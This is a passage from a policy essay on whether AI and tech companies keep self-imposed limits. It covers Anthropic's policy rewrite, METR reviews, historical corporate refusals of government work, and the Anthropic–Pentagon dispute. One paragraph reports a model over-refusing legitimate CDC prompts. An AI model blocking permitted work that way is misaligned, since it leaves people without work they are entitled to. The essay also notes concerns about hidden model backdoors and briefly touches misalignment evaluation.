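Anthropic attributes its new policy at least partly to competition. In the policy, the company describes the problem as one of collective action. It cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. A board member contrasted the new flexibility with tying the company "to the mast", although commitments are meant to bind a company in that way.

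These statements all come from one interested party, and blaming rivals is more comfortable than admitting that a promise has become too burdensome. Two of Anthropic's reasons would also apply to a company with no rivals. Its tests would be just as ambiguous, and the highest security standard would be just as far out of reach. But such a company could wait for better tests and security, and would lose only time. Competition therefore probably mattered by making Anthropic unwilling to keep a promise that was already difficult.

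Some of the change may also have happened because people changed their minds. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite inside Anthropic, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake from the start. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports this view but sees the rewrite as abandoning many earlier commitments, and notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them.

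The rewrite took effect in the same month that the government cut off Anthropic over its limits on military use, but timing alone is weak evidence that the two are connected. Anthropic didn't mention the Pentagon in its stated reasons for the rewrite, and the rewrite concerned different limits from the dispute with the government.

The simplest explanation for the timing of some smaller revisions is that Anthropic found its own rules hard to meet, which could happen without competition. In May 2025, the same month it began applying its stricter security standard to its models, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late under its first policy, and extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. It said the longer interval would prevent rushed tests,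 which is plausible.

### Would a lone pause help?

The best defense of the rewrite is that a pause by one company might make things worse. If the most careful developer stops, its customers can go elsewhere, its researchers may fall behind on the newest models, and lawmakers may listen to it less. Dario Amodei made a version of this argument in October 2026, in reply to criticism from AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. He said that a company can raise the whole industry's standards far more effectively from the frontier (reply reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

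Calvin had listed nine things that seemed to conflict with Anthropic's stated mission, including the rewrite, deals for $500 billion in computing power, and the comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded the company could have handled some of them better but defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety measures that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, such as its support for California's AI safety law, its strict filters on biology questions, the delay of its Mythos model and its clash with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that the losses were substantial, but thinks other considerations compelled the company to act in several cases.

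Anthropic's history weakens the argument that acting alone is futile. The company says that its first framework, which it adopted alone, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to produce similar ones within months. Copying a framework is much easier than stopping work, and in Gan's model rivals slow down only partly when one lab does, but the record suggests that developers do respond to each other. Another weakness is that any developer can make the same argument, and if each believes it is more careful than the rest, none of them will ever stop.

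In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, so that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It says it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

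OpenAI would not break its promise by using this clause, because it disclosed the exception in advance. That is more honest than making an absolute promise and withdrawing it later, as Google did with its pledge not to work on weapons. But the clause weakens OpenAI's promise when competition is strongest. If every developer adopted a similar clause, one reckless release could give them all a reason to relax their commitments. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the clause's conditions have been met.

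### What outside reviewers can do

A company can also fail to carry out promises it has left unchanged. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models over eleven months, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. These filters are among the costly safeguards that Amodei cites. The company had not noticed the gap earlier and revised its February risk assessment because of it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosure. This looks like a mistake rather than a concession to competition. Anthropic admitted the problem in one of the new risk reports, which counts in their favor, but outsiders knew nothing about it until then.

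METR has reviewed parts of these reports, and in May 2026 it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR published an updated review alongside the original. So outside criticism had some effect on what the company told the public.

METR's October review concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".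 They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on much greater access. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. According to the study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, but it means competition also limits what the public can check.

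One of the thresholds in Anthropic's framework is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

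Amodei has promised to go further and give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that this would not be real oversight. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings is some evidence of its independence. But Gyges is right that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and METR can't stop a release or impose a fine.

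### Investors and employees

Anthropic's plan to go public gives it another reason to describe its safety commitments accurately. On November 10, 2026, it told investors in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes before listing, that it had met its framework's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The filing came five days after METR's November publications, but there is no evidence that METR prompted it.

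Investors can sue over materially false statements in such a filing, so Anthropic's description of its safety policy now carries a legal risk that a blog post does not. Securities law protects investors from being misled, but it doesn't entitle them to make the company follow its safety policy, and many of them would lose money if it paused. Under the February 2026 text, reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to work such as stronger security research and more thorough records of its AI development, but commits it to slow down only if one of the conditions about competitors applies.

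Employees are better placed than investors to see whether a company is keeping its promises. Anthropic has a process for reporting breaches anonymously, promises to protect those who use it, and says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. But these protections are also voluntary commitments, so employees who rely on them are trusting the company to honor them.

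OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard such cases can be to judge. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

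The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that lets outside evaluators in still has secrets to protect, and the researchers may have broken a reasonable rule. But even a justified dismissal could make their former colleagues more cautious about what they tell METR, which has no legal powers and so depends heavily on what employees are willing to share.

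## What happened when technology firms refused government work before 2026?

Google left the Pentagon's Project Maven, a military AI contract, because its employees objected, even though they had no legal power to make it leave. Other firms have refused to sell to a government or to help it with surveillance. In most of these cases the government got what it wanted anyway, either from another supplier or by using the law.

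### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones collected far more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software to pick out objects in the footage and help target air strikes on the Islamic State. Google won part of the work that September through a contractor called ECS Federal, and kept quiet about it. After journalists revealed the contract in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and nearly a dozen resigned. On June 1 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would complete the contract, which ran until March 2019, but would not renew it.

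Google's executives had played the contract down as worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. That would have been about 0.2 percent of the $137 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in that year. Google's managers had wanted the work, and the company gave it up because of its staff.

Days later Google published AI principles, which it called "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions. It pledged not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help others do so, or surveillance tools that violated "internationally accepted norms". It said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The pledge might not have ruled out Maven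 itself, since Google could have argued that the software's main purpose was to save analysts time by labeling objects in video.

Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until its Maven contract ended, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project. The Maven team then kept using them, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon were happy to take Google's place, as was Palantir, a data-analysis software company whose Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System, which the military now uses to view Maven's detections and plan strikes.

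In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract by $795 million, to more than $1 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025). The system had more than 20,000 users by then, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* notes. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began at the end of February 2026. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

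Google's refusal may still have slowed the military. One member of the Maven team blamed the company's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021, arguing that AI on the drone's cameras would have saved them. The accusation comes from someone with a stake in the project, and Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. But if it is even partly right, the refusal did harm, which is hard to reconcile with the criticism that leaving Maven changed nothing.

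Google's weapons pledge lasted less than seven years. On February 4, 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reported that Google had removed the passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its website. Google's *Responsible AI*, a blog post published the same day, announced new principles without mentioning weapons. Google wrote that billions of people now used AI, that governments and international bodies had published their own standards, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. The company would now assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks".

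There is a reasonable case for this change, since a company that sells a general-purpose technology will struggle to ban one kind of use outright, and an elected government has a better claim than Google to decide how a country defends itself. However, the old principles already allowed much military work, so Google could have helped the Pentagon without dropping them. The new text also promises much less. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new text's reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

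Google's employees also have less influence than they did. When the company agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, about a thousand people signed a letter of protest, but management went ahead. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites a former employee who had resigned over Maven and who said that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal. Google could also point out that several competitors had accepted similar terms.

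### Facial recognition and the police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies stopped selling facial recognition software to US police. IBM withdrew its general-purpose product altogether and condemned the use of the technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of its software, Rekognition, and asked Congress to regulate the technology, according to EPIC's *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020). Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a national law "grounded in human rights".

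These decisions cost the companies little. IBM's facial recognition business was already minimal, and The Hustle's *Big Tech is social distancing from facial recognition, sort of* quotes the Associated Press's judgment that leaving it was "unlikely to affect its bottom line". Microsoft said it had no such sales to US police at the time. Amazon did have police customers. The best known, a sheriff's office in Oregon, was paying about $7 a month for its searches, according to a 2019 Washington Post report. The companies may have given up future sales, which nobody can measure, but they also gained favorable publicity when selling to the police was unpopular.

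Police departments had plenty of other facial recognition suppliers. CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* (2020) pointed out that the three companies had never been the main suppliers, and that Clearview AI, NEC, Ayonix, Cognitec and iOmniscient all intended to keep selling. Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements* cites a policy associate at Georgetown Law's privacy center, who said that companies most people had never heard of held most of the contracts. The three refusals therefore removed well-known brands from the market but barely reduced the supply.

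Amazon's promise also did not commit it to stop working with federal clients such as the FBI, as Consumer Reports noted. Amazon extended its police ban indefinitely in 2021, but in January 2024 FedScoop reported that a Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project using Rekognition. Amazon could say that it had kept its word, because its ban covered only police departments.

The companies' argument for a pause was stronger than their small sales suggest, because they hoped it would give Congress time to write rules for every supplier. Democrats introduced a police reform bill that same week with limits on facial recognition in body-camera footage, but it never became law. Some cities did act. Portland, Oregon, banned its agencies, including the police, from using the technology that September. The ban stopped them from buying it from Clearview as well as Amazon.

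### Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence

Microsoft went further in 2025, when it cut off an existing customer. Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency (NSA), wanted to store the phone calls it intercepted in Gaza and the West Bank. After its commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021, the unit began moving large amounts of intelligence material onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The archive grew to as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data center, and people in the unit described its ambition as "a million calls an hour". The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* recounts these details from an investigation by the Guardian and two Israeli publications.

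The investigation appeared on August 6, 2025. On September 25, Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the investigation and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Smith based the decision on Microsoft's standard terms, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

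Microsoft probably did not act on principle alone. Employees had protested at its headquarters, and investors were asking questions. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* argues that storing the data in Europe also exposed Microsoft to action under EU law, and that this alarmed the company. If so, the case is weaker evidence about self-regulation than it first appears, because Microsoft acted partly out of fear of regulators.

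Microsoft's loss was limited. It still supplies the Israeli defense ministry with software, cloud computing and AI services such as translation, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The employee campaign No Azure for Apartheid had demanded an end to all ties with Israel's military. The general manager of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary left, along with other senior staff. Israel also had much less power to retaliate than the US government would have, because it could take its business elsewhere but could not shut Microsoft out of the American market.

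The unit appears to have moved its archive out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced the cutoff. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's request for comment, so the transfer to Amazon remains unconfirmed. The digital rights group EFF asked Google and Amazon about their own services and got no substantive answer.

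Some evidence suggests that the cutoff caused lasting difficulties. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported on court filings in the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the attacks of October 7, 2023. Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, had given the FBI six recordings of phone calls. It told the FBI that it had been unable to open the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked access. The defense asked the court to stop the authentication of the copies, and the court had not yet ruled. The cutoff was meant to counter mass surveillance, but it hampered a criminal case, and the main archive had probably already been moved elsewhere.

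Microsoft found the breach only because journalists had found it first. It does not look at customers' content in such investigations, so it reviewed its own emails, accounts and other business records, and Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not obtain. An earlier review had cleared Microsoft, in part because "those who knew most told the least", according to IHRB. Privacy is a good reason not to read customers' files, but a company that can't see what its customers are doing can't reliably enforce a ban on mass surveillance. Nadella's meeting with the unit's commander suggests that Microsoft could at least have asked more questions before it provided the storage.

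Microsoft has since promised to review national security contracts more strictly before signing them and has given employees an anonymous way to report misuse. According to Lawfare, the case is part of a larger change in which governments' dependence on cloud companies gives those companies practical power over state surveillance. That power is greatest when a service is hard to move, but Unit 8200 seems to have needed only days to move most of its data.

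### Apple and the FBI

A government that can't find another supplier may try to compel the one it has. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone imposed delays between passcode guesses and could erase its data after ten wrong ones. The FBI wanted Apple to write software that removed both protections so that agents could try every combination.

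Apple refused and challenged the order. It argued that the software could unlock other phones if it leaked, that prosecutors with more locked phones would soon ask for the same help, and that the All Writs Act, a 1789 law, did not let a court force a company to create a product. The FBI also had a strong case, because it had a warrant, the attacker's employer owned the phone and had agreed to the search, and the request concerned one device. A Pew Research Center survey found that 51 percent of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38 percent thought it should not.

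Apple risked its reputation as well as its legal fees by resisting the government. But it sold its phones partly on their security, and obeying might have hurt its business more with customers abroad. Outsiders can't tell how much of its resistance was commercially motivated.

The case ended without a ruling on appeal. On March 21, the day before a hearing, the government said that an outside party had shown it a possible way to get into the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data. In 2021 the Washington Post identified the outside party as Azimuth Security, a small Australian firm. Senator Dianne Feinstein had put the price of the help at $900,000. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI had gone to court before its technical staff had finished asking their outside suppliers, one of which had already largely developed a solution.

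The FBI got into that phone despite Apple's refusal, but it got less than it had asked for. James Comey, then the FBI's director, said the method it bought worked only on a narrow range of older iPhones. Police now buy unlocking tools from specialist companies such as Cellebrite, while Apple redesigns its phones to defeat those tools. A refusal restrains a government somewhat if it forces the government to keep buying new methods, even if it rarely protects the owner of a particular phone.

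### Phone companies, Yahoo and the power to compel

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the NSA asked US phone companies for their customers' calling records without a court order. USA Today reported in 2006 that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had agreed and that Qwest had refused because it doubted the request was legal. Verizon and BellSouth disputed the report, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that those two had contracts with the NSA to supply the records. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, confirmed that Qwest had refused.

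In court papers made public in 2007, former Qwest chief executive Joseph Nacchio claimed that the NSA had withheld a valuable contract from the company after he declined to take part in a program he thought illegal. He said the agency had approached Qwest in February 2001, months before the September 11 attacks. Nacchio had a strong motive to make this claim. Prosecutors had charged him with selling Qwest shares while he knew the company would miss its targets, and he wanted to argue that he had expected secret government contracts to make up the shortfall. The jury convicted him on 19 counts in 2007 without hearing that defense.

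Joseph Nacchio's claim that the NSA retaliated against Qwest could still be true, since his conviction for insider trading doesn't show that the agency treated the company fairly. But the lost contract doesn't prove retaliation, because companies lose contracts for many reasons and the documents that might settle the question were classified. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether the government punishes firms that refuse, and better evidence of how hard it is to check a refusal made in secret.

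Qwest's refusal probably did limit the program for a time. USA Today reported that it left a gap in the NSA's database, because Qwest served about 14 million customers in the West and Northwest and no other company could supply all of their local records. But in May 2006 a secret court began ordering phone companies to hand over records in bulk, so a company that refused after that would have been defying a judge. The orders continued until a 2015 law ended this form of bulk collection.

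In 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that let the government demand the communications of people it believed to be abroad without a warrant for each one. Yahoo refused to comply, arguing that the demands violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in secret, ruled against Yahoo in April 2008.

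When Yahoo asked to delay compliance during its appeal, the government proposed a fine of at least $250,000 a day that would double every week. Refusing for four weeks would have cost Yahoo at least $26.25 million, and four more weeks would have added at least $420 million. Yahoo gave in that May but continued its appeal. It lost in August, when the higher court accepted that the government needed no warrant to collect this kind of foreign intelligence and found the government's safeguards adequate.

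The government could make Yahoo do the work, so it did not need another supplier. Yahoo's defeat may also have discouraged later resistance. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to search its users' incoming emails for US intelligence, and that executives had complied partly because they expected to lose in court. Yahoo called the report misleading and said no such system existed on its servers.

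While Yahoo was fighting its case, Congress was considering how to treat companies that had cooperated. Phone companies faced about 40 lawsuits alleging that they had illegally helped the government spy on their customers. In July 2008 Congress required courts to dismiss such a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written assurance that the program was lawful and authorized by the president. Courts then dismissed the cases, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene in 2012.

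Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith during an emergency and should not have to second-guess the government's lawyers. They also feared that companies facing lawsuits would refuse to help next time. But the risk of being sued was one of the few things that made cooperation risky. By removing that risk after the fact, Congress taught companies to expect protection if they helped. Yahoo, by contrast, had faced ruinous fines for asking a court to decide.

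### When refusal worked: execution drugs

Drug makers have restrained US states much more effectively than technology companies have restrained governments. Until about 2010, most states with the death penalty used sodium thiopental, an anesthetic, in lethal injections. Hospira, the only US manufacturer, planned to move production to Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that none of the drug would reach executioners. Hospira could not give one and stopped making the drug in January 2011.

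States turned to another sedative, pentobarbital. In July 2011 its Danish manufacturer, Lundbeck, changed its distribution system to keep the drug away from prisons. That December the European Union required exporters of both drugs to get permission for each sale, which national authorities had to refuse if they had reasonable grounds to think the drug was for an execution. Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, tightened controls on its own products in 2016. By then, more than 20 American and European companies had restricted sales for executions.

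These companies gave up very little revenue, since executions use tiny quantities of drugs that hospitals buy in bulk. Hospira's decision did, however, deprive US hospitals of a useful anesthetic. The refusals still caused long delays in executions. South Carolina's drug supply expired in 2013, and the state carried out no executions between May 2011 and September 2024. Ohio's last execution was in July 2018. Its governor, Mike DeWine, then postponed one after another because the drugs were hard to get, and warned that manufacturers might stop supplying the state's hospitals and health programs if it misused their products.

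Nationally, executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016. Drug shortages explain only part of the fall, because juries were also imposing fewer death sentences and courts were blocking some executions. But the shortages were severe enough that states turned to unusual suppliers and substitute drugs. Some bought from a wholesaler that operated out of a London driving school. Others tried to import drugs from India, and federal officials seized some of the shipments. In 2014, Oklahoma used a different sedative, midazolam, to execute Clayton Lockett, and the execution took 43 minutes.

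States eventually found better workarounds. Texas and other states bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and passed laws to keep the suppliers' names secret. South Carolina found a supplier within months of passing such a law in 2023. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in March 2025. The United States carried out more than 40 executions in 2025, the most in over a decade.

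The drug makers' refusal lasted as long as it did because only a handful of companies made the approved drugs and European law stopped any EU exporter from undercutting the others. The states also needed a physical product, which ran out or expired, whereas the Maven team could keep running Google's algorithms after Google had left. Even so, most states determined to carry out executions found a way within about a decade.

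### The cases against the three tests

| Case | Did the firm keep its limit at a real cost? | Did refusal change the outcome? | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google and Maven** | For a time. It gave up the contract, then dropped its weapons pledge in 2025. | Perhaps some delay. Palantir and others took over. | Partly, through leaks and staff |
| **Facial recognition** | Mostly kept, at little cost | Very little. The main suppliers kept selling. | Partly. The announcements were public, but most contracts were not. |
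| **Microsoft and Unit 8200** | Yes, after the breach came to light, at limited cost | Some lost access. The main archive had probably moved. | Only after journalists investigated |
| **Apple and the FBI** | Yes, at some legal and political risk | The FBI got into the phone, but with a narrower tool. | Yes, largely through public court filings |
| **Qwest and the NSA** | Apparently. The alleged retaliation is unproven. | It probably left a gap until court orders began. | No, not at the time |
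| **Yahoo** | It resisted until it faced heavy fines. | Some delay, then compliance | No, not for years |
| **Execution drugs** | Yes, at little cost to most makers | Yes. Some states stopped for years. | Partly. State secrecy laws now hide suppliers. |

A few well-known cases can't show how often companies refuse governments, or how often refusal works. These cases became public because someone leaked, sued, protested or made an announcement. Google tried to hide its Maven contract, and the public did not learn until 2013 that Yahoo was the company in the surveillance case. Companies that quietly accepted similar requests would mostly be missing from the record, so the cases probably make refusal look more common than it is.

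They may also make refusal look less effective. If a company declines to bid and the agency drops the project, there is no replacement supplier for a journalist to find and often no story. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* calls for companies to publish their government contracts. That would expose more of the work that companies quietly accept, but it would still miss the work they turned down before there was a contract.

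## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and defense contractor. Anthropic sued in two courts. One court struck down most of the government's actions, and the other upheld the Pentagon's decision to keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

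### From supplier to "supply chain risk"

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on undisputed facts. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, and in July Anthropic won one of the four contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited the two that later caused the dispute.

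In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a contract for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email. Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" memo on January 9, 2026, during the negotiations. It had a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

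US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, that same month, reportedly with Claude's help. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reportedly asked how the Pentagon was using its model, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict operations it disliked. Michael later told the court that, in a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. He didn't name any step Anthropic took to stop it, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

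Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. On February 26, Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

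At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

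Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received it the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### The Pentagon's case

Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the laws that govern war and surveillance, but neither can change Anthropic's usage policy. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argued more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. It added that a supplier able to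 withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

This argument does not depend on the Pentagon wanting to do either of the prohibited things. It says it does not intend to use Claude for them, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But the boundaries of "mass surveillance" and "lethal autonomous warfare" are unclear. Someone must decide whether they include a missile-defense system that fires by itself, or a search of foreign messages that also picks up Americans' replies. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at the December 4 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. A commander under attack cannot do that, and Anthropic would know much less than the commander about what was at stake.

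The Pentagon could also point to a case in which Claude had failed a government user. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but the model's built-in caution had unintentionally blocked legitimate public work. A similar refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths.

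Michael went further in a four-page memo of March 2, which became the basis for the designation. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation if it felt the Pentagon had crossed its red lines, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Because no buyer can fully inspect how a large AI model works, the Pentagon has to trust the company that trained it. Michael argued that Anthropic had lost that trust by fighting the Pentagon in the press while negotiating with it in private.

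### Anthropic's case

Anthropic made a technical argument about weapons and a mostly legal one about surveillance. Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but said today's frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. In a January 15 email to Michael, he wrote that the proposed limits came from what the company knew of its models' failures, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. A manufacturer is usually the first to know when its product is unsuitable for a job, and most customers would want it to say so.

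Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in surveillance, in ways that existing law did not anticipate. US agencies can, for example, buy commercial records of people's movements without a warrant. The labor of reading such records by hand used to protect most people's privacy. A model that can combine millions of records removes that protection without breaking any law, so a promise to act lawfully protects people less than it seems to. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

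The weapons argument gives a supplier a stronger reason to set limits than the surveillance argument does, because it rests on knowledge that the supplier has and the customer lacks. But it will eventually stop applying, because models keep improving. The surveillance argument could remain true however good models become, but it is an opinion about what the law should be, and Anthropic has no better claim to settle that question than anyone else.

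Both sides probably exaggerated how much the limits could do. According to Lin, the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them at the Pentagon and could not see how the department used Claude. If the military had broken them, the company could have claimed breach of contract, but only if it found out. This makes Hegseth's talk of a veto hard to justify. It also means that no outsider could have checked whether the Pentagon was observing the restrictions Anthropic had risked so much to keep.

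### Elected officials and the freedom to say no

The two sides agreed on more than their public statements suggested. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Nobody in court disputed that the Pentagon could choose a different supplier. The two sides disagreed about what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms.

Sellers often set conditions without governing their customers. An architect who refuses to design prisons does not set prison policy, because the state can hire another architect. On this view, the Pentagon's argument from democracy gave it a good reason to buy elsewhere but no reason to punish Anthropic. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch, and Hegseth told the company on February 24 that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

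The argument is stronger when a government has no alternative. If one company controlled an essential capability, or if every leading developer adopted the same two limits, their terms would work like a law nobody had voted for. The Pentagon was some way from that position, but it could not replace Claude immediately. Anthropic said Claude was reportedly the department's most widely used frontier model, and Hegseth allowed six months for the transition, during a war with Iran.

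Self-regulation therefore involves a trade-off, because when a supplier is harder to replace, its refusal achieves more, but the Pentagon's complaint also deserves to be taken more seriously.

Democratic legitimacy also limits what officials can do. Congress had passed laws that let the government buy commercial products on commercial terms, and others that define when the Pentagon may exclude a supplier, but it had not voted for "any lawful use". Officials who go beyond those laws are overriding elected legislators too. Congress can stop suppliers from restricting lawful military uses or write the restrictions itself, and members have since introduced bills on the subject.

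### The three laws

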